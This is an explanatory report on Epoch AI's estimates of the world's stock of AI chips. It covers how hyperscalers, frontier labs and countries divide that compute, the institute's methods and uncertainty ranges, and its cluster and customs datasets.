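# Epoch AI's data on how much AI compute hyperscalers and frontier labs control

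## What Epoch AI counts and how it estimates the world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that publishes open data on the chips, data centers, money and models in artificial intelligence. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on hundreds of machine learning models. They founded the institute after a 2022 paper on how much computing went into training such models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Epoch AI is interested in computing power, or compute, because how much of it exists, and who has it, limits what anyone can do with AI. Developers need compute to run experiments, to train models (when a model learns from data) and for inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

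Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations since 2022 listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Epoch also does contract work for companies whose compute it estimates, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. It does not lobby. In *What is Epoch?*, it admits that it disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, too narrowly. None of this is evidence of bias in the chip data, and Epoch publishes its code, so skeptics can rerun the estimates with other assumptions.

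An AI chip is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Hyperscalers are the largest data center companies, here Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most advanced models.

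### Owning, using, locating and training

Discussions of who "has" the most compute often conflate four questions: who owns the chips, who uses them, where they are, and which models were trained on them. For example, Amazon owns the Trainium chips at its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes them to Amazon. Anthropic rents those chips for its own work, so the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attribute them to Anthropic. Adding the two sets of figures together counts the chips twice.

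The owner's nationality does not establish where a chip is, because American hyperscalers build data centers abroad and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China. A count of chips also does not show how much computing went into a particular model, because the same machines may be used for a training run one week and for serving customers the next.

All four questions start from the number of chips in existence.

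### From revenue to chips

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, but they do publish revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore estimates the number of chips mainly by dividing revenue from AI chips by the average price of a chip.

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its data center revenue in two parts, compute and networking. Epoch excludes networking, which covers cables and switches, and subtracts a further 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch then splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors. For the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia said its new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue.

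Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, so Epoch bases a price range on press reports and analysts' estimates. For a Hopper-generation chip (an H100 or its successor, the H200) sold in 2024, the range is $25,000 to $32,000, so a billion dollars of revenue could mean anywhere from about 31,000 to 40,000 chips. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from every uncertain range, calculates the chip count, and repeats this many times. The published figure is the median of the results, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The top of most of these intervals is about twice the bottom, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

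The last step converts counts of different chips into one unit, the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Slower chips count for less than one H100e each. One example is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules on sales to China. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2025, equal to about 54,000 H100e.

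Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more steps, because Google designs TPUs for itself and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65 percent of that was for custom chips, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. No TPU price is public, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the costs of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly and then allowing for Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60 percent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. For the TPUv7, this method gives a median price of about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50 percent more chips.

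The quality of the evidence for the remaining designers varies widely. AMD's accounts combine AI chips with ordinary server processors, so Epoch has to estimate the split. The Chinese designer Cambricon publishes unit sales in its annual report. Epoch has no revenue model for Huawei and instead weighs analysts' figures. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch favors the higher number because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail.

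Epoch's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figures are close partly because Epoch adjusted its model after comparing it with Nvidia's count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch fixed a bug that had kept its Hopper count too low, found that the corrected count exceeded Nvidia's, and raised its price assumptions slightly to compensate. Blackwell is therefore the fairer test, and the model's estimate was about 15 percent low, which is respectable for a method that relies on press reports of prices.

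Epoch's estimate for Amazon was further off. Epoch first inferred from satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and wrote in a note in the January data that it was relatively confident the number exceeded 2 million. In February Amazon put the number at 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted that figure in March. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the error of 1.1 million chips amounted to about 0.7 million H100e, or about 5 percent of the world total at the time. A large error for one company can therefore have little effect on the world total, which makes the total more reliable than the figures for individual companies.

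### The world total

Epoch AI published its first total, more than 15 million H100e, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It appeared on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The servers, cooling and other equipment around them would roughly double that power draw.

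By May 2026 the figure had risen to about 20 million H100e in cumulative sales by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the difference arises because the January data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the start of November 2025 and missed most of the final quarter. Chip designers sold more than half of the 20 million in 2025.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter through chip sales had grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. An older Epoch estimate of 3.3 times per year, a doubling every seven months, is higher than the current one because it fit a single trend to all the data since 2022, including the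 2023 surge. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

Epoch updated its sales data in late November 2026, and the 20 million figure is now almost a year old. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100e. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times per year, the first three quarters of 2026 added about 19 million more, for a total near 40 million by the end of September. This is a rough extrapolation from Epoch's trend, not an Epoch estimate, but the one large part of these sales that Epoch has published points to rapid growth. Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of the institute's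 hardware research, compared with about 0.8 million a year earlier by the January estimates. The number of chips was close to 800,000 in both quarters, so almost all of the increase came from faster chips.

### Chips that are sold but not running, and chips outside the count

Some of the chips Nvidia has sold are not yet running. Nvidia books its revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished servers must then be sent to a data center and installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if this takes one quarter, which is its reference case, or about 12 million if it takes two. Reports from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, give some support to the shorter delay. Its installation time was about three months in May 2025 and had fallen to weeks by the end of the year. But CoreWeave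 measures from when the hardware arrives, so its figures leave out any time the chips spent with an assembler. The stock is growing so fast that a delay of one quarter lowers the total by a fifth.

Epoch's count leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold, which lowers the estimate. Epoch also does not subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that the last two years make up the large majority of everything ever sold. The total would barely change even if many chips from 2022 had been scrapped.

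The count also omits several chip designers. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has released little information about its Maia chip, and Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also sell AI chips. Epoch AI believes that all of these together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, though it acknowledges that it has not researched most of them in depth. The omission is tolerable for the world total but matters somewhat more for comparisons between hyperscalers, because the count includes Google's and Amazon's custom chips but not Meta's and Microsoft's.

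### The weakness of the H100-equivalent

Epoch AI calls H100e an "imperfect proxy" because it is based on chips' specifications on paper. Comparing chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic is reasonable, since the major labs now use 8-bit numbers widely for both training and inference. The choice of format also makes little difference, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed on most chips, so the ratio between two chips is about the same in any format.

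A more serious problem is that H100e doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. Large models also run across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. The arithmetic units therefore spend much of their time waiting, and faster arithmetic helps little if the memory and links stay the same. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but Epoch counts each as exactly one H100e. A Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100 and counts as two-thirds of one.

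The gap is widest for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, because the record they must keep fetching grows as they work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* identifies this long-context work as the most likely to run short of capacity. In November 2026, Epoch's Jason Li published an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, which compares hardware on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. Li applied it to the sales data and found that the world's capacity for agent-style inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times.

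The average H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, so a total in H100e understates how quickly the capacity to run agents is growing. Two companies with equal totals may also differ considerably in how many agents they can serve, depending on which chips they bought. Li's index measures inference only, so it does not show that training capacity has grown faster than the H100e figures indicate.

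## Estimates of which companies own the chips and which labs use them

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing its sales estimates among the buyers. Through 2025, Google kept its TPUs and Amazon kept its Trainium chips, renting them out but not selling them, so Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's stock, are harder to assign because they went to a wide range of customers and Nvidia rarely discloses what any one of them bought.

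### From Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft's chips

Nvidia tells investors how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. For most of 2025, it put the share from "large cloud service providers" at about 50 percent. Epoch AI takes this group to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which has no cloud business. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that all five companies together accounted for slightly over 50 percent and that its other customers were growing faster.

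Epoch relies on analysts' estimates to split the group's purchases. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta, and this implies a share of about 18 percent for Microsoft. Epoch uses the 19 percent figure. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and Epoch assumes that Microsoft bought nothing else from Nvidia, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue is 19 ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21 percent.

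Epoch then checks these shares against capital expenditure (capex), the money that companies report spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which get most of their AI chips from Nvidia. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, during an AI spending boom. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. It kept Microsoft's at 21 percent, although a separate model based on Microsoft's capex of about $110 billion gave 18 percent. The capex check can show that a trend is implausible, but it cannot determine whether Microsoft's share is 18 or 21 percent, a difference equal to a seventh of the company's Nvidia purchases.

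The last adjustment is for bulk discounts. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. Let *d* be the discount and *h* the hyperscalers' share of the market. At a full price of *P*, a hyperscaler pays *P*(1 − *d*) per chip, while the average across all buyers is *P*(1 − *hd*). Dividing the average price by the hyperscaler's price shows how many chips a hyperscaler gets for the money that buys one chip at the average price:

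(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 0.5, the factor is about 1.03 for a 5 percent discount and 1.06 for a 10 percent discount. Microsoft's 21 percent share of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22 percent of the chips Nvidia sold outside China. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which would give Microsoft somewhat under 3 million. This estimate is simpler than Epoch's own model, which works quarter by quarter, and it leaves out the AMD chips in Microsoft's total.

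The evidence on Oracle is thinner, because only one firm has estimated its purchases. Epoch AI infers a share of 7 to 8 percent for 2025, mainly from Oracle's capex. At that share, Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year. Its largest site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI is the tenant, held about 250,000 H100e by September. Oracle could plausibly have put half its new chips there, but this is only weak evidence for the estimated share. For AMD, Epoch extrapolates from a single Omdia estimate for 2024, in which Meta received about half the units of AMD's main AI chip and Microsoft 30 percent. This matters most for Meta, since AMD supplies about a fifth of its total compute.

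### Who owned what at the end of 2025

Google owned the most AI compute, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs accounted for about 3.7 million of that (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch's figures for the other four companies, without intervals: Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

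Google's lead looks solid. Epoch AI's model gives an interval of 4.3 to 5.9 million for its whole fleet, and even the low end is well above the central estimate for Microsoft. Meta's interval is 1.9 to 2.8 million, so it could rank above or below Amazon. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a ranking can hold even when intervals overlap. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, for example, Microsoft and Meta both own more, and the one with the larger share of Nvidia's sales is still ahead.

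Google's lead is not new. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that Google's TPUs were equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, based on a SemiAnalysis report that the TPUs drew over a gigawatt of power. That estimate compared chips by 16-bit speed, while the current estimates use 8-bit speed, so they are not directly comparable.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. This matches the rounded figures in Network World, which add up to about 14.25 million H100e out of 20 million. Much of the rest belongs to "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, had about 852,000 H100e, including chips still waiting for power. Elon Musk's xAI had about 550,000, and Chinese companies held a little over 5 percent of the world total.

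Some sources give lower figures for the hyperscalers. On April 10, 2026, Network World reported Epoch's figure as "more than 60%", and Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that the share was "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent. A data error probably explains the gap, since the newsletter names the same five companies. On April 15, Epoch AI corrected its data, which had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other" and inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. With that million added back, the five companies' share falls from 71 to 68 percent, close to two-thirds. The 71 percent figure reflects the correction, so it is the one to use. Epoch's methodology also puts the hyperscalers at around 60 percent of Nvidia compute, but that figure excludes TPUs and Trainium.

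The 71 percent figure runs only through the end of 2025. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and it had not extended the published figure as of late November 2026.

### From gigawatts to OpenAI's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they used in 2025, so Epoch can learn little about their compute from sales records and estimates it mainly from electricity data. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

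Epoch AI converts power into chip counts using the power each chip draws, including the cooling fans, processors and network equipment in its server. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs roughly 690 of them. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at the time, after a delay for installation. On that basis, Epoch estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100e, or about 917 per megawatt.

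CoreWeave, for comparison, reported 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it was running about 781,000 H100e, or 919 per megawatt. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch used Nvidia's sales mix for both companies. CoreWeave's 2024 figures are a better test because the company disclosed chips as well as power. It added 197,000 GPUs that year, nearly all H100s and H200s, along with 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. That is within 2 percent of the figure Epoch calculated from server specifications.

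Epoch also estimates OpenAI's total from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at typical rental prices implies 1.64 million H100e, close to the power estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000 H100e. The main doubt about the power method is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch sees a 10 percent chance that they cover whole buildings, which would lower the estimate considerably.

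Anthropic has published no such figures for 2025. The best available number, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to make Anthropic look small. Epoch uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing per watt than Blackwell, and arrives at 1.19 million H100e. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo, yet reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference, as could Anthropic adding most of its capacity late in the year. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic alone held about 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million is plausible.

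### Why Google DeepMind and Meta are harder

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, use chips that their parent companies own. Epoch has reasonable estimates of the parents' fleets but little information on how the parents divide them.

For Google, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that the company owned and estimates that 69 percent, or 3.4 million, were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its computing for machine learning serves Google Cloud. DeepMind's work falls on both sides of that line, because Cloud includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main model. Epoch assumes that DeepMind accounts for about 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

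0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

This gives about 1.6 million H100e. Google has disclosed neither the 35 percent nor the 57 percent. Epoch infers the first partly from Google's position behind Anthropic and OpenAI in sales to businesses. For the second, it notes that Google's parent company spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 under a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40 percent of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, since consumer use of Gemini would then leave almost nothing for search and advertising.

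The AI lab's share of Meta's chips is hard to estimate because Meta also uses the same kinds of chips for its recommender systems, the large and lucrative models that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch assumes that the lab gets about half of Meta's working chips, with a range of 33 to 80 percent that it calls "vibe-sy". It bases this partly on an offhand remark on a podcast.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025:

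| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet and an assumed split |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo, Amazon's campuses |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet and an assumed split |
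| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements on its data centers |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has acquired. Epoch's documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median, 635,000. The table does not show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, because DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's.

### The five labs' share of the world's compute

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That sum and the percentages below are this report's calculations, not Epoch's estimates. The labs' share is 31 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 38 percent of the 16 million running by then if installation takes one quarter, and 51 percent of the 12 million running if it takes two.

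The 31 percent figure is too low because it compares chips that labs were using with chips that may not have been installed yet. The 51 percent figure is too high because, if installation takes two quarters, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running too, and the estimates for their labs have to come down. With Epoch's figures for a two-quarter delay, the sum drops to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 percent. This supports Epoch AI's May 2026 statement that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's compute. That remains uncertain because DeepMind and Meta could both be near the top of their ranges.

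The count also depends on whether it includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the labs' models. Epoch leaves out of OpenAI's total the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise that total by up to 25 percent. Epoch does include the equivalent chips for Anthropic, roughly 10 percent of that lab's compute, because Anthropic pays for them.

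### Who controls a rented chip

According to Epoch AI's FAQ, the ownership data are meant to show which companies control the world's AI compute, and they assign rented chips to the cloud company. But the cloud company only partly controls chips on a long lease. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and SemiAnalysis calls five years typical. During such a contract, OpenAI decides whether the chips are used to train a model or serve customers, and the owner cannot simply rent them to someone else. The owner regains power when the contract ends or the lab needs more chips.

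The labs needed much more compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion over the year, about three times what it spent in 2025. By May the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent, and Epoch AI named these two labs as the most likely cause. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told Network World that hyperscalers can influence "pricing, terms, and availability" when customers have no alternative.

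According to Epoch AI, Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, equal to about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026. That comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price SemiAnalysis found for three-year contracts in August 2025. The gap may not all be a price increase, because the deals may differ in length and in what they include. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but it was still short enough of chips to pay this price.

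In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic data center capacity that its own lab, SpaceXAI, was using. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with over 220,000 GPUs, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone is equal to about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal moves the rented chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the data on use but doesn't change the ownership data, because SpaceX still owns them.

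Some owners have less freedom than this. CoreWeave got 45 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, and another 20 percent from a second, almost certainly OpenAI, so it can hardly turn either away. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and re-rents them to its own customers, so it decides who uses chips that are listed under another company in the data. Labs can also protect themselves by using several suppliers. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave in April.

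Anthropic is becoming an owner too. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects about a gigawatt of them to arrive during 2026. A gigawatt is roughly 600,000 of these chips, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Google will not be able to reclaim these chips or raise the rent on them. Epoch's rule that every TPU belongs to Google no longer holds for 2026, and Epoch plans to revisit it.

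Most of Anthropic's growth still depends on contracts with other companies. In April 2026 it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. The SpaceX lease costs $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. A long contract protects a lab from rising prices, but the lab must still pay if demand for its models falls short.

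## Databases of individual computing clusters and of large models

Company accounts give totals for whole companies but little detail about individual machines, so researchers have to list the machines one by one to find out which exist and how they have grown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does this for GPU clusters, also called AI supercomputers, which link many AI chips to work on one job. Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University wrote the paper with James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim of Epoch AI. The dataset covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025.

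### Building the list

The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 12 days at a time. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. The language model GPT-4o extracted names and chip counts from these pages, yielding about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and Epoch's database of AI models. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper withholds the analysts' methods and any details that could identify the Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware.

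A system qualifies if it uses AI chips, is on a single campus, and, when it began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. This threshold rises with the leading system's performance. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025.

Each entry is also labeled by how certain the researchers are about it. A rumored $200 billion Meta campus, for example, is labeled "Unlikely" in Epoch AI's published table. The full list had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 99 that fell outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 with a label below "Likely", and 113 that were only planned. That left 470 systems, including some from before 2019.

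### Growth, and Colossus as an example

The performance of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 per year, doubling every nine months. About half of this growth came from using more chips and half from using faster ones. Power needs and hardware costs roughly doubled every year.

The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It had 200,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households use. The researchers estimated that its hardware cost $7 billion, but warn that their cost estimates can be off by a factor of three in either direction.

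The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips. Colossus was over 50 times as fast, which implies growth of only about 1.9 times per year. The higher rate comes from a regression on 57 systems that opened in 2019 or later and ranked in the world's top ten at the time. The regression leaves out Summit and several other large machines from 2017 and 2018, which lie well above the trend line. The researchers don't know whether those machines were the largest until 2021 or whether their searches missed some later ones.

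### Industry's share

Companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent, with the rest under mixed ownership. El Capitan, the largest public system, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

These shares come from a sample that Pilz and colleagues estimate covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. Coverage also varies by company. They found 43 percent of the H100s that Meta said it had, 5 percent of Google's H100s, less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips.

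Governments usually publicize their supercomputers, while companies often have commercial reasons not to disclose theirs, so industry's true share is probably higher than 80 percent. If the dataset included half of all public clusters and a tenth of everything else, industry's share would be about 91 percent. The 1 percent rule could overstate industry's share because it excludes small clusters, which universities often own, but the effect is probably minor because small clusters add little to the total.

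Industry's 80 percent share of the computing power does not show how many companies hold it. The paper gives no shares for individual companies, because the dataset contains 149,000 of Meta's H100s and only 8,000 of Google's, which would make Google look like a minor owner. The ownership estimates, in which five hyperscalers hold 71 percent, are the better source for how computing power is divided among companies.

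### The American and Chinese shares

In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the performance in the dataset and China about 15 percent. China's share had been around 40 percent at the start of 2022, but the researchers are unsure whether that peak was real or a result of their limited coverage. Colossus alone makes up nearly a quarter of the American total, so a single machine can change these shares considerably.

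Missing data lower both countries' totals. The American total omits most of Google's TPUs. The Chinese total includes only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and the dataset has no usable data on Tencent's clusters. To see how much they had missed, the researchers compared their Chinese total with an estimate of all 16-bit computing in China by the market research firm IDC. The dataset covered 10 percent of IDC's estimate in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024, in line with their estimate of its coverage worldwide.

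That check still leaves a wide range for China's true share. The share is about 8 percent if the dataset covers 20 percent of Chinese clusters and 10 percent of all others, and about 26 percent if those rates are reversed. The lower figure is more plausible because coverage of China was 20 percent in the latest year and IDC's total includes some computing that does not belong in the dataset.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. This is right for China's total compute, but the dataset undercounts compute in every country, so its estimate of China's share could be too high or too low.

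China's share also depends on the unit. The 15 percent is a share of 16-bit speed. The dataset has 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union, so China's share of H100e is at most 11 percent. It is lower probably because many Chinese sources give a system's speed but not its chips. If that speed is a 16-bit figure, dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, makes the system count for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison.

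### What has replaced the cluster dataset

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a summary of the paper, promised regular updates, but these appear to have stopped. In December 2026 the online table still listed an Oracle cluster as "Planned 2025", and the Federal Reserve's charts of existing clusters, published in February 2026, end in July 2025. The dataset is useful for studying 2019 to mid-2025, but not the present.

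For current systems, Epoch tracks large data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch tracked more than 60 sites, operating or under construction, with a total of about 12 million H100e. Three were in China. Liang reports that the 12 million is about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of 44 million H100e, but the trend in chip sales suggests only about 31 million by the middle of 2026. The 12 million probably includes chips that the unfinished sites do not have yet.

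Site-level tracking allows comparisons between individual projects. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call Horinger one of China's largest data centers. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, roughly twice the ratio between the US and Chinese totals in Epoch's customs data. China may therefore be further behind in the size of its largest sites than in total compute, although two sites are limited evidence.

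### Why estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent

Epoch AI published its customs data in October 2026. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so Epoch AI can use trade records to trace them from there. By this method, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

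The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The report also gives China's share as 18 percent by number of chips, which means the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. It wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so these two extra figures deserve some caution.

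The three main estimates measure different things:

| Data | What determines the country | Period | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster dataset | Location of known clusters | Operating in March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Customs records | Where the chips ended up | Added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership data | Nationality of the owner | Sold by the end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |

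The American figure in the last row counts only the five hyperscalers. Adding CoreWeave and xAI raises it to 78 percent. That is higher than the 72 percent located in the United States, as expected, because these companies also have data centers abroad.

Smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out, explain most of the gap between the two lower figures for China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. The ownership data give China just over 5 percent of the world's 20 million H100e, or a little more than 1 million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9 percent, close to the customs figure, while the low and high estimates raise it to about 7 and 13 percent.

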